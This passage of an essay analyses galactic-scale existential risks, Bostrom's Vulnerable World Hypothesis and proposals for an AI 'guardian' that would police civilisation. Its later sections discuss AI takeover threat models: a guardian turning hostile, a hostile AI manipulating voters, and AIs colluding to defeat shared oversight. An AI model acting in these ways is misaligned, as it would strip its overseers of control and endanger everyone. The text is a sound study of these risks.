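For superintelligence and self-replicating machines, the first premise depends on whether attackers can overcome a civilisation that is ready for them. In 2025 Stone thought they could. He wrote that people have created countries over thousands of years, but that nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He could not imagine a defence against a self-replicating probe that studied its target's defences and redesigned itself to beat them. He expected an evil superintelligence to defeat a benevolent one for the same reason.

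Finnveden went through Stone's list of threats and disagreed about most of those he felt able to judge. He pointed out that the case for deadly probes described them killing young civilisations with little technology. An advanced civilisation could probably watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they became too strong. He also expected defenders to have the advantage against superintelligences and aliens. Social collapse worried him, but he didn't think it would spread everywhere from a single starting point. He remained especially concerned about vacuum decay.

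His main argument for defence was that to destroy something far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small target, which can dodge. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has applied this idea to a war between two galaxies, each with a civilisation that controls all its stars. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented the analysis in 2026. In principle, the attackers could combine the light of their stars into a beam of 10^35 watts. Based on the energy figure given earlier, such a beam could take Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second, without warning.

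But the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. Gunners there would see a target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second right after the light they saw had left it, it would be about 160 billion kilometres from where they expected when the beam arrived, 1,000 times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

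Fast projectiles can correct their course as they approach, but they travel more slowly than light, so defenders can see them coming. Defenders can make a projectile miss without destroying it, by using a laser to blind it and push it slightly sideways. This takes far less energy than launching the projectile did. Invasion ships are even worse for the attacker, because they have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

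By 2026 Stone had come to share this view. He wrote that basic physics seemed to favour the defender, though the size of the advantage was hard to determine. But his argument is about attackers *inside* a galactic civilisation, where distances are much shorter. The next table applies the same reasoning to closer targets.

| Distance to the target | Age of the attacker's information when a beam arrives | Distance a target drifts at 1 metre per second | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
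|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 13 months |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 63 million km | 110 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |

Even at 10 light-years, a small habitat could easily dodge a beam by moving 630,000 kilometres, about 50 times the width of Earth. But the attacker would have to search an area about 60 billion times smaller than in a war between galaxies, and a projectile at 99 per cent of light speed would give only about five weeks' warning. Planets can't dodge at all. Defenders therefore have the advantage only if they live in scattered, moving habitats, and that advantage shrinks as their enemies get closer.

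An attacker would do best to hide self-replicating machines among the habitats and let them multiply. Wiblin thinks a mature civilisation could find and destroy them, but only if its monitoring worked almost perfectly, even while beams and projectiles were hitting the monitors. This is the race between destructive and protective machines described earlier, on a larger scale. A defender with every other advantage can still lose if it detects the machines too late.

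Millidge's analysis also assumes that both sides have discovered every useful technology and that nobody can exceed the speed of light. It therefore doesn't answer Stone's worry about unknown threats, since nobody can plan a defence against a weapon that depends on undiscovered physics. Stone guessed that he had listed fewer than half of the threats that exist. Against weapons we can describe, the evidence favours the defender. An AI that wanted resources would have little reason to attack a spread-out civilisation, because the war would use up more than it could win. An AI that wanted to end all life for its own sake might attack anyway, but its targets would be just as hard to hit.

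### Settlements that lose touch

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, two settlements could be so far apart that light from one would never reach the other. A threat that spreads no faster than light couldn't spread between them. In the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one reader noted that in 100 to 150 billion years, our small group of galaxies will be cut off from everything else. He hoped that people could get the same protection much sooner by sending ships in opposite directions at close to the speed of light.

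Another reader, Dan Keys, corrected the arithmetic. Speeds near that of light don't simply add. Two ships that each leave home at 70 per cent of light speed separate at 94 per cent of it, not 140, so a signal from one can still reach the other. Only the expansion of space would eventually prevent this, after about 20 billion years according to a figure Keys got from OpenAI's o3 model.

A rough calculation gives a shorter time. On a map that shows galaxies at their present distances, a signal sent t billion years from now will never get further than about 16 × e^(−t/17) billion light-years. Two ships that left in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would by then be 2 × 16 × (1 − e^(−t/17)) billion light-years apart on the same map. They lose touch for good when

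2 × (1 − e^(−t/17)) > e^(−t/17)

which happens when e^(−t/17) falls below 2/3, after about 7 billion years. Ships that kept up 70 per cent of light speed would need about 9 billion. In either case, the settlers would have to avoid a galactic disaster for longer than Earth has existed.

Some settlers might survive a disaster that came sooner. If a vacuum bubble started at home, those at the edge of the expansion would have a head start, and the bubble might never catch them if they kept moving at almost the speed of light. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who travel at exactly light speed and may trigger vacuum decay in any galaxy as soon as they settle it. With an expected 1,000 triggers across all the space they can reach, about 1.2 per cent of the settled galaxies in the model survive, nearly all of them at the outer edge. If settlers travelled noticeably more slowly than the bubbles,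 almost no settled galaxies would survive.

The argument for backup copies requires settlements to be independent and able to replace one another. Settlements that have lost touch are independent, but they can't replace one another. Suppose a billion groups of galaxies are cut off from each other, and each faces the same constant risk of dying out. On average, the last survivor would last only about 21 times as long as a typical group, because the expected time is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to one billionth.

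Separation helps much more if each group has some chance of becoming safe by itself. If each of the billion groups had a 1 per cent chance of lasting for ever, at least one almost certainly would. That would be enough for a civilisation that only wanted to survive somewhere, but it wouldn't protect the people in the 990 million groups expected to die.

### Builders beyond anyone's control

A civilisation could refuse to expand, or let only harmless settlements leave home, but it couldn't impose either policy on aliens it had never met. Stone titled one section of his post "If aliens exist, there is no long-term future". If other civilisations spread independently, each adds to the number of builders who could create a vacuum bubble, and one could already be on its way and arrive with almost no warning.

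Joseph Chu, another commenter, thought our existence was evidence against this, since other civilisations have had billions of years to start a disaster that would have reached us. He inferred that either we are alone in the galaxy, the dangers are exaggerated, or somebody benevolent is preventing them. Stone answered that only survivors can look back, the same bias that weakens the evidence about killer probes. Our survival is especially poor evidence about vacuum decay, because we could not detect a bubble that was still a thousand years from reaching us.

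Stone's conclusion is still too strong. Only a finite number of alien civilisations can ever affect us, because bubbles that start too far away will never reach us. If m civilisations come within reach and each has a chance p of starting a disaster with no defence, our chance of surviving them all is (1 − p)^m. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is about 90 per cent with ten civilisations and 0.004 per cent with 1,000. The number of civilisations within reach could also be zero, since humanity may well be alone in the observable universe.

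Spreading out before aliens arrive would help against threats that a prepared civilisation can resist. If defence is as strong as Millidge thinks, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and Wiblin expects the universe to end up as a stable patchwork of owners. Humanity would be an easy target today because everyone lives on one planet, whose orbit is predictable far into the future. Wiblin thinks humanity could have backups on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years.

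Early expansion has mixed effects on the risk of vacuum decay. Settlers who filled a galaxy could prevent new civilisations from arising there, which would reduce the number of aliens building devices that could trigger the decay. But unless something restrained the settlers, every system they filled would also contain builders of such devices.

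## Whether a guardian could keep a civilisation safe

Spreading out would be much less dangerous if something could stop every settler from building a weapon that could reach all the others. A guardian is an AI or institution with that power. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that a civilisation may need something like a guardian even if it never leaves its home planet.

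Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but can't put them back, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept them from drawing a black one. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If they had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, a single angry student could have destroyed a city, and governments could not have prevented this by confiscating all the world's glass.

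According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

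Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention could cause extinction. He mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe, which is the one that matters for lasting safety.

He describes four kinds of black ball, and hostile AI could be any of them. The AI cases in the table are illustrations, except for the race between developers, which is his own example.

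| What the invention does | Bostrom's example | A version with AI | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets small groups cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | A cult trains a deadly superintelligence | Policing within every state |
| Rewards powerful actors for destructive acts | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Developers race to launch unsafe systems | Rules that bind states |
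| Rewards many people for small harms that add up | Much worse global warming | Companies each hand machines a little more control | Rules that bind states, sometimes with policing |
| Causes a disaster nobody foresaw | A physics experiment that destroys Earth | Everyone trusts an AI that turns out to be hostile | Better knowledge, since even a united world would go ahead |

### Why Bostrom turns to policing

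Giving up new technology would mean ending invention everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. Slowing only the most dangerous research can buy time, but it doesn't solve the problem if attack always remains easier than defence.

Changing people's motives would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, or all eight billion, a range of about 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only if the number needed to destroy it lies between the old total and the new one. If every power of ten is equally likely, the chance of that is log₁₀ 2 / 3.9, or about 8 per cent.

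This leaves much stronger policing within states and much stronger global government. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

The more destructive the weapon, the more reliable the system must be. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the police missed one in a thousand of them, eight would get through. Civilisation could survive that if each destroyed a city, but not if any one of them could destroy everything. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 per cent, the police could miss no more than about one in 800,000. They would also arrest innocent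 people. If the system wrongly accused one innocent person in 100,000, that would be 80,000 people, ten for every real plotter.

### Doubts about the hypothesis

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One weakness is that it sets no date. A thousand years without a black ball would not refute it, because the next ball could still be black. The hypothesis could still be true, but nobody can judge from it alone how urgently to act.

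The urn also makes invention look more random than it is. Researchers can often see that a line of work is dangerous, and Bostrom accepts that the balls should have textures that hint at their colours. The urn also contains protective inventions. If these arrive before a technology that would otherwise be a black ball, or soon enough after it, that technology may do little harm. The hypothesis therefore depends on a dangerous technology staying ahead of defences long enough to do serious harm, and the evidence on whether AI will do so is mixed.

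The size of the apocalyptic residual is another guess. Very few groups have tried to kill people indiscriminately on a huge scale, and they have failed. But the residual isn't zero, since al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Harsh surveillance might increase it by radicalising people who would otherwise have stayed harmless.

Bostrom uses the Cold War to argue that governments shouldn't wait for a crisis before building stronger institutions, but it is equally good evidence that they won't build them in time. Both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and never agreed to get rid of them.

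### What a guardian would have to see and do

A superintelligence might succeed where governments failed. Stone suggested in 2025 that an aligned superintelligence could watch all activity across a galaxy and prevent another from emerging. The guardian could also be a human institution that relied on AI for surveillance.

Acting first matters because an AI is much easier to stop while it is still in training than after it has copied itself to many places or built its own factories. By then, a guardian that starts late can lose even with greater resources. Bostrom thinks there could be as little as hours or days of warning before a dangerous discovery spreads, so people must build the controls in advance, though he suggests they could leave most of them unused.

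A guardian on Earth would need to know where the powerful computers are and what they are running. It would also have to watch for secret chip factories, laboratories that could make new diseases, and launches that might carry machines out of its reach. It would have to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, and quickly cut off power to the dangerous ones or seize their equipment. If it could only issue warnings, it would depend on others to act on them.

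The guardian might not have to be a superintelligence. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss institutions that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They note that such an AI may have difficulty supervising one much more capable than itself, so the institution might have to forbid any AI superior to it. This kind of guardian should be easier to align than a superintelligence, but the civilisation would have to forgo the possible benefits of superintelligence, including any in medicine or defence against aliens.

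The watching would be expensive at first. Finnveden and his co-authors put the 2022 price of chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain at about $10 an hour. Watching one person round the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year. They report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that trend continues, the annual cost would fall to Bostrom's $140 in 11 to 36 years.

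### Stone's six requirements

A civilisation that spread across a galaxy would need far more. Stone lists six requirements for a government that could protect it:

1. It spreads ahead of the civilisation, or at least along with it.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a disaster that would end the civilisation, or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
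4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone who tries.
6. It can find emerging alien civilisations, and either become part of them or work with them.

Stone says the third, fourth and fifth "basically describe God", a being that knows everything and can do anything. He therefore thinks people might have to create a superintelligence before they settle other stars, and he wants a ban on interstellar travel until they have solved the problem. A few early ships wouldn't necessarily ruin the plan, because later, faster ships could overtake them.

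A single mind could not make every decision for a guardian that spanned the Milky Way, because a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The guardian would have to consist of many copies that could each use force without asking permission, so one faulty copy would be a heavily armed threat to its neighbours.

Knowing every route to disaster is probably the hardest requirement. A guardian can't watch for a weapon that depends on physics it hasn't discovered. It could do the research itself, but the research could cause the disaster, because the fourth kind of black ball in the urn destroys even a careful experimenter.

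The second requirement conflicts with another of Stone's ideas. He considers permanent astronomical suffering worse than extinction, so he suggests that the government might include a back door that lets people end the civilisation if it fails to prevent such suffering. Anyone who wanted to destroy the civilisation for other reasons would also look for this back door.

### Milder designs

In 2026 Stone looked for alternatives that would leave people freer. He reasoned that a galactic disaster becomes inevitable only if space contains many powerful actors who are independent of one another. A civilisation could therefore protect itself by limiting the number of actors, their power or their independence.

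A guardian could limit each settlement's resources to less than a disaster requires. Only an enforcer would have more, so it could easily enforce the limit. Stone notes that settlements could pool their resources, so the enforcer would also have to watch their communications. The limit would work only against threats that take enormous amounts of energy. It would do little against self-replicating machines, which can start from almost nothing. It might not prevent vacuum decay either, since the trigger could need very little energy, though the equipment might be very large.

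Shared norms could replace the enforcer. If one settlement exceeded its limit, the others would unite against it, as states have sometimes done against a would-be conqueror. No single ruler could turn the system into a tyranny. But Stone expects that among billions of settlements with different values, some would often decide the limit was foolish and join forces to break it.

A third design, which Stone takes from Jacob Watts, builds monitors into the infrastructure of every settlement. They would check for a few forbidden projects and instantly delete all other data. They could alert others but would have no power to act themselves. Bostrom makes a similar proposal for Earth, which he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each would see only what it needed. This seems the best of the designs for privacy, but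 somebody still has to respond to the alerts, and whoever programs the monitors decides what they keep.

Finally, every settlement could run the same AI and receive updates about new dangers from a central source. Stone notes that the settlements would then all behave in roughly the same way, so the chance of a disaster would be close to either 0 or 1. This removes the problem of a single reckless settlement among billions. But any mistake in the shared AI would affect every settlement, so the civilisation would depend on one system, much as it would with a guardian.

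A guardian might be unnecessary if advanced civilisations tended to reach the same moral conclusions independently. They would only have to agree not to risk destroying everything. Stone considers this possibility one of the strongest reasons for optimism, but we know of no other advanced civilisation to compare with ours.

### Whether it could last

*What is lock-in* uses Bostrom's term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If an AGI singleton has stable values, those values are locked in on Riedel's definition. A guardian that ruled in this way would have to keep its aims for as long as the civilisation wanted protection, which might be billions of years.

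Storing the guardian's aims accurately is the easy part. A computer can keep several copies of its data, compare them regularly and reset each bit to the value most copies hold. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, independently of the others, and the aims fill a trillion bits. With three copies compared once a year, about three billion errors would go uncorrected over a billion years. With nine copies, the chance of even one uncorrected error in that time would be about one in eight million. A fire or earthquake can damage many copies at once, so the guardian would have to keep them far apart. Finnveden and colleagues add that a copy could be an entire mind, able to judge situations its makers had never considered.

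Keeping the guardian faithful to those aims is harder, because it has to learn about a changing world, and doing so might change its values. For important decisions, Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting fresh copies of the original AI, giving each a different account of the situation, and having them debate the answer. Other AIs would regularly return to an earlier, well-tested state. If some line of thought kept changing the guardian's values, a sufficiently cautious institution could stop anyone from pursuing it, or halt progress in philosophy altogether.

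They argue that earlier regimes collapsed for reasons that need not apply to such an institution. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth. The death of a leader need not threaten it, because software can be copied. It could rely on loyal AIs instead of soldiers and officials who might change sides. It could also survive volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts that blocked out sunlight, because it wouldn't depend on crops.

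*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could probably last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper is less confident that the AIs would stay faithful than that data could be preserved or rebels defeated. It is also unsure about computer security, since one successful attack might do more damage in a world with centralised power. The remaining threats are physical events that affect the whole universe, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and alien civilisations, which the paper considers the most likely of the three to upset a stable order. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this may be the most important century in history.

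The guardian wouldn't have to be perfectly stable at the start. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine an institution that makes itself secure for a few decades, then uses that time to become secure for centuries. Permanent survival requires the risk of failure to keep falling like this. If the guardian had a 10 per cent risk of failure in its first century and halved that risk every century afterwards, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of never failing. But the argument hasn't been tested in practice, because nobody has built an AI that kept the same values for even a century.

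### What it might cost

The methods that would preserve a good guardian would preserve a bad one equally well. A dictator with loyal AI soldiers would have little to fear from a coup, and a dictator who existed as software would not have to die of old age. Bostrom uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system that is built but left switched off, and accepts that building one creates a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. He also considers rulers who no longer need their subjects, because AI can police the country and robots can do the work. Such rulers could kill most of their people without wrecking the economy. Bostrom thinks they would usually have less reason to, since they would be rich and secure.

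He thinks the risk of tyranny doesn't settle the matter, because people who build a careful system in calm times might prevent others from building a much worse one in a panic. That is possible, but anyone who wanted such power could make the same argument. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, who study international politics, asked in 2023 whether "existential security" would safeguard humanity or globalise power. "Humanity" cannot give orders, so some particular government, company or group of experts has to speak for it. If the alternative is extinction, whoever speaks for humanity can present almost any objection as reckless. This criticism doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary, but it is a reason to ask who would control the guardian before asking how well it would work.

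The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related case against settling space in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that expansion would make catastrophe more likely, partly because asteroid defences can double as weapons, the problem Thorstad raised. He also fears that it would encourage oppressive, hierarchical government. If he is right, Stone's demand for a godlike ruler is a reason not to settle space. A civilisation confined to one solar system could manage with a much less powerful guardian, though it might have to stop people from leaving and could do nothing about distant aliens.

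A well-meaning guardian could also make a mistake permanent. Most people in 1700 accepted practices that most people now consider terrible, and a guardian built then might still be enforcing them. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. This seems clearly better than fixing a detailed set of values, but a hostile AI that couldn't defeat the guardian might persuade the voters instead.

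The worst possibility is that the guardian itself becomes the hostile AI. It would already have the weapons, surveillance and authority to eliminate rivals, so it could skip the hardest parts of a takeover. Its developers would have to prove beforehand that it was safe, and nobody can yet do that for an AI with such wide powers.

### One system to trust instead of many

Without a guardian, people have to trust everyone who ever builds a superintelligence. With one, they mostly have to trust the guardian. As before, b is the number of new superintelligences each year and h the chance that each is fatal. If the guardian stops a share d of the deadly ones in time, and has a chance g of turning hostile each year, the yearly hazard is approximately

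λ = b × h × (1 − d) + g

The guardian lowers the hazard only if g is smaller than b × h × d, the danger it removes. If rogue builders create a risk of 1 per cent a year, a guardian with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of turning hostile is a large improvement. If they create a risk of one in a million a year, the same guardian makes the world about a thousand times more dangerous.

The guardian might also be hostile from the day people switch it on. The next table shows how long people would have to live without a guardian before their chance of destruction matched that risk. It assumes that a guardian that is not hostile at the start never fails and stops every threat.

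| Yearly risk without a guardian | If the guardian has a 10% chance of starting out hostile | If it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 years | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 105 years | 690 years |
| One in a million | 105,000 years | 690,000 years |

A civilisation that hopes to last for billions of years could therefore accept a guardian that would be far too risky for people who only want a safe century. But it could often do better by waiting before building one. If the civilisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, waiting 50 years would reduce its chance of survival by about 5 per cent. The delay would be worthwhile if research during that time cut the chance of a hostile guardian from 20 per cent to below about 16 per cent.

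The table assumes that the risk without a guardian never falls. If better defences would reduce that risk anyway, a guardian is much harder to justify. The table also counts only the risk of destruction. For anyone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, the risk with a guardian should also include the chance of tyranny.

Dividing the guardian's power among several AIs could reduce the trust it requires. If three separately designed AIs each had a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and none could use force without another's agreement, the chance that at least two were hostile would be 2.8 per cent. That figure assumes that one AI being hostile doesn't make the others more likely to be. AIs from similar training might share the same fault, and they might find a way to collude, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Requiring agreement would also slow the guardian down,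 which could be fatal if the threat doubled every day.
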